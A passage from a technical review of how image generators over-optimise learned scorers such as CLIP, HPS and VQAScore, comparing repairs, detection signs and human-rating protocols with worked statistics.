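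In their experiments with the smaller Janus-Pro generator, training on HPS and an object detector together earned a consistency grade of 0.319 from GPT-4o, compared with 0.296 for HPS alone and 0.291 for the detector alone. But training on ORM, the prompt-matching scorer, reached 0.321 by itself. The combined training still produced oversaturated colours, which the team attributes to HPS, and it didn't remove the warped and duplicated objects that appeared under every reward.

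### Learning from human choices

Reward models such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPS learn from people's choices between images. *AutoRubric-T2I* describes the usual method. Training assumes that the chance of a person preferring image $a$ to image $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

and adjusts the scorer until these chances agree with the recorded choices. This gives the scorer something CLIP never had, namely information about which generated images people think are better. But people may choose an image for its looks, so a preference isn't necessarily a judgement of fit. The paper finds that such scorers often give too much weight to bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and people in the picture. Its remedy is a set of explicit rules, which can reveal that an attractive image has failed on the details of its prompt.

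In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues compared these scorers with VQAScore, described earlier, which scores an image by a model's probability of answering "yes" to a question about it. The model processes the image and the question together, whereas CLIP embeds the image and the text separately and then compares the embeddings. Processing them together should help with prompts where the relations between words matter.

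The team used each scorer in turn to pick the best of three and the best of nine images for 800 prompts. The images came from the generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL. Three annotators rated every image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt.

| Basis for the choice | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
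| CLIP | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| HPSv2 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.57 | 3.62 |
| ImageReward | 4.16 | 4.15 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| PickScore | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| VQAScore | 4.23 | 4.33 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Human ratings | 4.46 | 4.68 | 3.84 | 4.12 |

These human ratings cover two stages of the same search, which is rare. When CLIP chooses among DALL-E 3 images, the average rating rises slightly for the best of three, then falls below that of a random choice for the best of nine. This is the pattern expected from over-optimisation, but the fall is only 0.04. If ratings vary by about one point from image to image, an average over 800 prompts is uncertain by about 0.035, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With SD-XL images, the ratings of CLIP's picks kept improving.

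VQAScore's advantage is much larger than that uncertainty, and it grew with the number of images. Choosing from nine images with VQAScore achieved about 40% of the gain from choosing by human ratings. The true share may be higher, because the last row uses the same ratings to choose the images and to judge them, so ratings that are high by chance inflate its gain.

Choosing among nine ordinary images is a mild test, however. Li and colleagues found that VQAScore miscounts large groups, overlooks small details and misreads ambiguous phrases, such as taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. A stronger search could exploit these errors. Like VQAScore, the target in Chen and Pan's October 2026 study was a model's probability of answering "yes", and people found that training on it made images match their prompts less well. That study used the generator's own scorer, so VQAScore might hold up better,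 but good results on nine images can't show whether it would.

### Asking a model to compare two images

Some recent methods ask a model which of two images is better instead of asking for a score. *Pref-GRPO* does this to correct a fault in the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier, where each image influences training in proportion to its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

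Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can make trivial differences look important. Four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training then reinforces whatever tiny bias separated the images. In training with a scorer called UnifiedReward, the score rose steadily while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

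Their method replaces $R_i$ with an image's win rate, the share of the other images in the group that a judging model ranks below it. They argue that win rates are more spread out than scores and less sensitive to small biases. It is doubtful that the wider spread helps, because the program divides win rates by their standard deviation too. If the judge ranks four images without ties or contradictions, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again give advantages of −1.34 to 1.34, however alike the images are.

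Win rates limit the effect of one extreme score. If three images score 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 and an exploit lifts the fourth to 0.50, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. With win rates from a full ranking, it would win every comparison but get an advantage of only 1.34. A model may also be better at comparing two images than at grading each alone. The paper reports a gain of 5.84% on the team's own benchmark, with a gain of 12.69% on lettering, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, not people, did the grading.

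In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack tested a pairwise judge with an artist who makes abstract line drawings by computer. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. The alternative was CLIP-IQA, which compares CLIP's scores for two opposite prompts, here "Good Design" and "Bad Design". The artist ranked 100 drawings by making 1,500 comparisons.

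Both methods agreed well with the artist's ranking, with rank correlations of 0.80 for the pairwise judge and 0.79 for CLIP-IQA. But neither method's top five included any of the artist's top five drawings, and each method's top 20 included only about nine of the artist's top 20. A search depends on the top of the ranking, so a high overall correlation can be misleading. The judge took about 16 minutes to make all 4,950 comparisons, while CLIP-IQA took less than a second.

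When the artist used the methods to evolve new drawings, the pairwise judge gave a stronger sense of control. But after several generations it often favoured drawings that were too dark and dense, and telling it to avoid them didn't fully solve the problem. This is one artist's judgement of taste rather than a measurement of fit, but it suggests that an instruction to avoid a fault may not be enough to keep a search away from it.

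### A separate penalty for artifacts

Hong and colleagues added a scorer, ArtifactReward, to detect unrealistic artifacts, which the other scorers missed. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains such artifacts, with a yes-or-no question. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program repeatedly rewrites the question to separate clean images from faulty ones, using about 200 labelled examples, while the model's weights stay fixed.

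On the 202 pairs described earlier, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161, the faulty one higher in 39, and tied twice. Its accuracy is 80% if ties count as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. The 80% may be too high if the pairs overlap with the examples used to write the question.

The team then trained the smaller Janus-Pro on several targets, with and without ArtifactReward. GPT-4o graded the results.

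| Target | Consistency, without and with | Realism, without and with | Aesthetics, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.296, 0.300 | 0.452, 0.576 | 0.612, 0.547 |
| Object detector | 0.291, 0.315 | 0.410, 0.555 | 0.440, 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.321, 0.334 | 0.475, 0.560 | 0.506, 0.510 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319, 0.334 | 0.481, 0.577 | 0.596, 0.521 |

Realism improved a great deal for every target. The generator trained against ArtifactReward itself, so this is the kind of fresh test that the shifted CLIP needed, although another model did the grading. Consistency with the prompt improved much less. This is clearer in the larger Janus-Pro, where adding ArtifactReward recovered only about half of the consistency lost by training on HPS. ArtifactReward penalises flaws such as warped limbs, so it can do little when the main scorer rewards the wrong content.

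### Whether a better scorer only delays the decline

Every repair described here produces another fixed scorer, which a strong enough search may also over-optimise. If so, better scorers only postpone the problem. Skalse and colleagues' proof about reward hacking supports this view, as do the new adversarial images for the shifted CLIP.

But postponing the decline can still help a lot. In the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to language models, halving $\beta$, the constant behind the decline, doubles both the distance to the turning point and the true value reached there. A turning point at 100 answers would move to about five million. Few users would make that many images for one prompt, so for most users the problem would be solved in practice.

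The argument is weaker for gradient ascent and for training a generator, which can easily move far from ordinary images. Newer scorers haven't removed the problem for these methods, as *AutoRubric-T2I* found with HPSv3 in May 2026. The largest commercial models might be harder to exploit, but Hong and colleagues and *Pref-GRPO* used them only to grade the results, not as targets for the searches.

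A later turning point also helps only if the search stops near it. A search that runs until the score stops rising can pass a late turning point as easily as an early one, and its final image may be no better. Ba and colleagues object that stopping early avoids a collapse without removing its cause. This is a fair reason to improve the scorer as well as stopping early.

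## Finding the turning point and re-checking against people

Only people's ratings can locate a turning point, but a search may produce thousands of images, and people can't rate them all. Several automatic signs suggest when a search has gone too far and which images are worth showing to people.

### Signs that need no rater

The simplest sign of over-optimisation is a score higher than that of real photographs that match the prompt. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people rate photographs and the output of four generators for 1,000 COCO captions. The table lists the paper's CLIPScores converted back to cosines.

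| Images | CLIP score | Human fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.30 | 4.78 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.31 | 4.35 |
| LAFITE | 0.33 | 3.73 |
| CogView2 | 0.27 | 3.55 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 0.27 | 2.96 |

LAFITE's training target included CLIP. Its images got the highest CLIP scores, yet people rated their match to the captions a point below that of the photographs. Stable Diffusion's images also scored slightly above the photographs, but it was not trained to raise CLIP's score, and its images matched their captions well. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over the photographs is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation, while a score of 0.5 is a clear warning. Checking whether images outscore photographs won't detect a decline that begins while scores are still below the photographs' level, and the check can't be used for prompts that nobody has photographed.

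A large drop in score on transformed copies points to a fragile exploit. Freiberger and colleagues blurred their three adversarial images one square at a time, with each square covering about 5% of the picture. The score fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever they placed the blur, although it fell somewhat less for the evolved image than for the other two. The scores of real paintings changed less, and the change depended on which part they blurred. Testing on transformed copies misses exploits made of large shapes and colours. If the search already averaged its score over transformed copies, as AugCLIP does, the test needs alterations that the search did not use.

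High scores on unrelated prompts suggest that an image has moved closer to text in general. The image that Freiberger and colleagues evolved for 25 class names averaged about 0.27 on the other 975 names, close to the usual score of a true match. To check for this, a program can score the image and some ordinary photographs against a few hundred random captions and compare the results. The difference may be smaller for an image made for one prompt, and the check misses errors specific to that prompt, such as a picture with a tiger's colours but no tiger.

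A held-out scorer that stops rising while the target score keeps going up is a more direct warning. *PromptEvolver* (2026), on recovering the prompt behind an image, describes it as common practice to evaluate with a different CLIP model from the one optimised. How well this works depends on how much of the error the two models share. Suppose that human fit follows $2t-t^2$ over a search, which peaks at $t=1$, and that the target score follows $2t$, so its error is $t^2$. A held-out scorer that shares a fraction $c$ of this error follows

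$$2t-(1-c)\,t^2$$

and peaks at $t=1/(1-c)$. If it shares a fifth of the error, it peaks at 1.25, when fit is still 94% of its maximum. If it shares half, it peaks at 2, when fit has fallen all the way back to its starting level. A scorer with exactly the same errors never turns down.

GLIDE's steering seems to have inflated a second CLIP model's scores in this way. Using several held-out scorers helps only if they have different weaknesses. Of the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images that Hong and colleagues collected, ORM gave both images the same score in 149, and MANIQA, an image-quality scorer, scored the faulty image higher in 122. A held-out scorer should therefore differ from the target in its training data and design. Even then, a continued rise in its score doesn't prove that the images still match their prompts.

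When a search trains a generator, a program can also track how much the images for one prompt vary. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, measure this as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different images, using an encoder trained to agree with people about which pictures look alike. Ordinary reward training made the images less varied, as in their example of a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant, but the zebra could still be in the right place in every image. Chen and Pan's control run also lost a great deal of variety with almost no loss on GenEval. Falling variety is therefore a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't measure how well they match the prompt.

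If a drawing is made of separate marks, a program can inspect it more closely by deleting one mark at a time and rescoring the picture. Fernando and colleagues found the two purple marks in their "apple" this way. They suggest occasionally using this method during a run to prune useless marks, but they seldom did so because of the computation required. A drawing with 200 marks needs 201 scorings, compared with two for a tournament.

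Deleting marks shows which ones the scorer relies on, but people still have to judge whether the picture needs them. If deleting a mark lowers the score but viewers think the apple looks just as good, the mark was probably an exploit. The method can miss an exploit that appears twice, since either copy alone may keep the score up. It is also of little use for finding errors spread thinly over the whole picture, like those in the blurring test.

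A trained detector can check for such errors directly. Freiberger and colleagues trained a filter on 60,000 images, half of them ordinary photographs and half the same photographs after 100 steps of their bounded search. The filter correctly classified 99% of a test set with the same split, but it would probably find nothing to flag in a clean picture of a cat facing the wrong way.

An even split of adversarial and ordinary images makes the detector look more reliable than it would be where adversarial images are rare. If it errs 1% of the time on both kinds, and one image in 1,000 in a large collection is adversarial, only about 9% of the images it flags would be adversarial. This matters less when checking the output of a long pixel search, where adversarial images are common.

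### Comparing early images with late ones

For people to check a search, a program has to save its best image at regular intervals. If the search trains a generator, the program saves the weights instead and later makes images from each saved version with the same prompts and starting noise. Raters then compare images from different stages without knowing which came first. *Generation Navigator* (2026) describes a suitable layout, with two unlabelled images in random left-right order and the option of a tie.

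Neighbouring stages may look almost the same, so it is better to begin by comparing stages that are far apart. If a program saves ten images and raters prefer the fifth to both the first and the tenth, fit peaked somewhere between the first and the tenth, and further comparisons can narrow the range.

The question put to raters must be about how well the image fits the prompt. If they are asked only which image is better, a handsome dog from late in the optimisation could beat an earlier image that also had the parrot the prompt asked for. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), a study of rating methods, asks raters "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" on a five-point scale. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) gives raters a checklist of what the prompt requires and tells them to ignore style. *Alchemist* (2025), on choosing training images for generators, has assessors judge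 relevance to the text, beauty, complexity and defects separately.

An alternative to pairwise choice is a guessing test, in which viewers who haven't been told the prompt try to pick it from a list. A drawing for "scream" might appear with "scream", "yawn", "singing" and "a mask". If 80% of viewers choose correctly for an early drawing and 40% for a late one, the picture has become harder to recognise.

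The difficulty of this test depends on the other options. With "a bicycle" and "a bowl of soup" as the alternatives, a very poor drawing of a scream would still pass. Each viewer should also see only one stage for a given prompt, because a clear early drawing reveals the answer for a late one, so the test needs more viewers than pairwise choice does. It suits abstract drawings, which viewers may not recognise at all, while pairwise choice suits modern generators, whose images are usually recognisable but get details wrong, such as the number of dogs.

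Reference pictures can help viewers who don't know the subject. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) asked raters yes-or-no questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products. Raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference pictures beside the image cut this to 2.5%. In a list test, showing reference pictures for every option would give viewers the knowledge they lack without revealing the right answer.

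### How many comparisons

Suppose raters really do prefer the earlier image 60% of the time. A study must be large enough to tell this from an even split. The usual standards allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no preference (the significance level) and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For a true preference of $p$, the approximate number of comparisons is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

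With $p=0.6$, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 comparisons. Detecting a 70% preference takes 47 comparisons, while detecting a 55% preference takes 783. *Alchemist* uses an exact binomial test, which requires slightly more.

The formula assumes independent votes. If three people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.4, the study needs 1.8 times as many votes, or about 350 instead of 194. If the claim is about a search method, the pairs should also cover many prompts, because a result from one pair of drawings applies only to that pair.

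Picking the highest-rated of many stages introduces another error. Suppose ten stages are equally good, and each has an average rating that is uncertain by 0.1 points. The highest-rated one will appear to beat the average by about 0.15 points through luck, which will look like a turning point. A second group of raters should therefore compare the apparent peak with the final image, and only their votes should count as evidence of a decline.

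### When raters disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if they had answered at random. An $\alpha$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and an $\alpha$ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Otani and colleagues found that the wording of the labels alone can greatly change how much raters agree. When the middle of a five-point scale for fit had labels such as "matches somehow", $\alpha$ was only 0.07. Labels that mentioned discrepancies, such as "has several minor discrepancies", raised it to 0.26. Agreement also depends on the prompts. In the main study, $\alpha$ for fit was 0.48 on ordinary captions but 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

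Careless raters can hide a decline. Otani and colleagues compared several ways of screening workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The most loosely screened group worked fastest, had an $\alpha$ of 0.10 for fit, and rated photographs only 0.31 of a point above Stable Diffusion's images. Workers with the site's "Master" status had an $\alpha$ of 0.44 and rated photographs 0.63 of a point higher. A real drop in fit could therefore look half as large to the first group as to the second.

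More raters also help, up to a point. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a large set of rated images, started with three ratings per image and collected three more whenever the first three differed by two points or more. In the experiments by Eldesokey and colleagues, agreement stabilised at about four raters when the question suited what was being judged. For lettering, a single yes-or-no question gave an $\alpha$ of 0.63, while marking each word right or wrong gave 0.89. The six raters all had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, so ordinary viewers may agree less.

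Otani and colleagues say in one place that ranking four generators reliably takes more than 100 prompts, and in another that it takes more than 500. The differences between generators were often large. Two stages of one search may differ much less, so neither figure is a safe minimum for finding a turning point.

Many studies don't report enough to judge their reliability. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on making images from text. Only 20 included human ratings, four of those gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported agreement between raters. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) reviews how earlier papers describe their human tests and notes that the GLIDE paper doesn't give its number of raters. It reports that in its own study, 33 people each made 25 comparisons for each of three generators, or 2,475 in all.

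Newer protocols are better in this respect. *KnowVis* (November 2026) trained its raters, had them pass a test, and calculated their agreement ($\alpha = 0.72$) before anyone discussed or changed a rating. All three raters gave the same rating 57% of the time, and they differed by two points or more about 13% of the time. But they rated image quality, beauty and overall satisfaction, not fit. A study of a turning point should also report which stages the raters saw, whether they knew the order, and how the program chose the images.

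### Stopping and choosing

Once people have located a turning point, later searches of the same kind can stop near it. But the step number doesn't carry over to a different scorer. In *Pref-GRPO*, images went visibly wrong earlier in training with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward. The step number may not carry over to a new prompt either, since a simple subject may reach its best likeness long before a complicated scene does. A step chosen from a few prompts will be too early for some pictures and too late for others.

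*RAISE* (2026) adapts the stopping point to the prompt. It lists the prompt's requirements, then repeatedly changes the starting noise, rewrites the prompt or edits the image, and keeps the highest-scoring result. After each round, a model checks the image against the list using a caption, the positions of the objects and a depth estimate. The search ends once the checker finds that the image meets the requirements, even if the score could go higher. The checker is a trained model and makes errors too, but stopping at this point should leave less time for over-optimisation than running until the score levels off.

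For a single picture, the easiest remedy is to show the user ten images saved along the run and let them pick one. They can keep an early image if it matches the prompt better than the final one. This takes a minute, adapts to each prompt, and avoids having to find the turning point. The user can't pick an image that the program didn't save, so the program should save images more often early in the run, when the picture changes fastest.

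### People who select during the run

A person can also steer the search before it goes wrong. On Picbreeder, an older website, users rather than a scorer chose which images would be the parents of the next generation. Fernando and colleagues note that a learned scorer makes such human selection unnecessary. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats Picbreeder with a vision-language model choosing the parents in place of users, over 20 generations. Replacing people saves a great deal of work, but leaves no one to notice when the model selects poorly.

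We can estimate the cost of human selection throughout a run from Otani and colleagues, who paid $0.05 for each rating task, which took a median of 18 seconds. At that rate, 194 comparisons would take about an hour and cost about $10. Having people judge all 100,000 tournaments in one of DeepMind's runs, which produces a single drawing, would take 500 hours and cost $5,000.

Having a person check occasionally takes far less work than having them rate every picture. In a search with 100 generations of 20 candidates, someone could look at the population every tenth generation and remove pictures that score well but don't match the prompt, which would take ten short checks instead of 2,000 ratings. This could work well against visible exploits that build up slowly, but a gradient search may need more frequent checks because it can change a picture quickly.

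Recent systems involve people, but often not in checking the scores. *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025) lets users guide an evolving simulation by typing prompts. CLIP still scores every candidate, so users can change the goal but can't correct the scorer's mistakes. The artist in Krol and McCormack's study could change the prompts and settings but faced the same limit. CLIP-IQA scored a messy drawing 0.86 and a good one 0.84, and the artist could do little to keep the messy one out of the next generation. Prompting for "insect-like form" did not seem to produce insects either.

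*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) works out what people want by asking them to choose between pictures. Its 64 participants made 1,199 recorded actions, or about 19 each, of which about ten per person were choices among the pictures offered. People will evidently make a dozen or so choices for an image they care about. The system used these choices to refine the prompt, but a search could use the same number to reject exploits.

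### Retraining the scorer on the failures

Comparisons between early and late images also produce training data. When raters prefer an early image with a lower score, they label a mistake by the scorer on the kind of image that CLIP's training lacked. A study with 194 comparisons and a 60% preference for the earlier image would yield about 116 such pairs.

Whether that is enough depends on what the retraining changes. About 200 labelled images were enough to reword ArtifactReward's question, while Gao and colleagues' language scorers needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. At 18 seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take ten hours.

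*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) instead adds a separate penalty for each known failure. Some reward models had encouraged garbled text that nobody requested, which can be caught by checking a single image. Other failures are a gradual drift that is hard to see in one image, so the penalty compares the new image with one the original generator made for the same prompt. This comparison could help with over-optimisation because the reference image comes from before the training.

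Penalties and retraining cover only the failures that people have already found, as the fresh search against Freiberger and colleagues' retrained CLIP showed. So each new version of the scorer needs another search, and people must rate the images that search produces.

### Over-optimising against the raters

Human ratings can also be over-optimised. Suppose three people rate each of 100 equally good images, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The highest average rating will be about 1.4 points above the image's true value, if the scale leaves room for it. New raters will rate that image about the same as the others. Choosing an image because of lucky ratings only wastes effort, as in best-of-n selection with a noisy scorer.

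A question that leaves something out does more harm, because every rater's answer leaves it out too. Kim and colleagues suspect that such a gap explains TextNorm's loss of image quality. A search that repeatedly used the list test could exploit it more crudely by writing the word "scream" across the picture, and nearly everyone would choose the right prompt. Raters who spend 18 seconds on an image may also miss a sixth dog where the prompt asked for five, so a search aimed at their votes might leave it in.

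As with a learned scorer, the protection is to reserve some raters who take no part in selecting images or training the scorer, and to have them judge the finished images with a different kind of question. For example, if the search used quick choices between two images, the final panel could work slowly through a checklist of everything the prompt requires.
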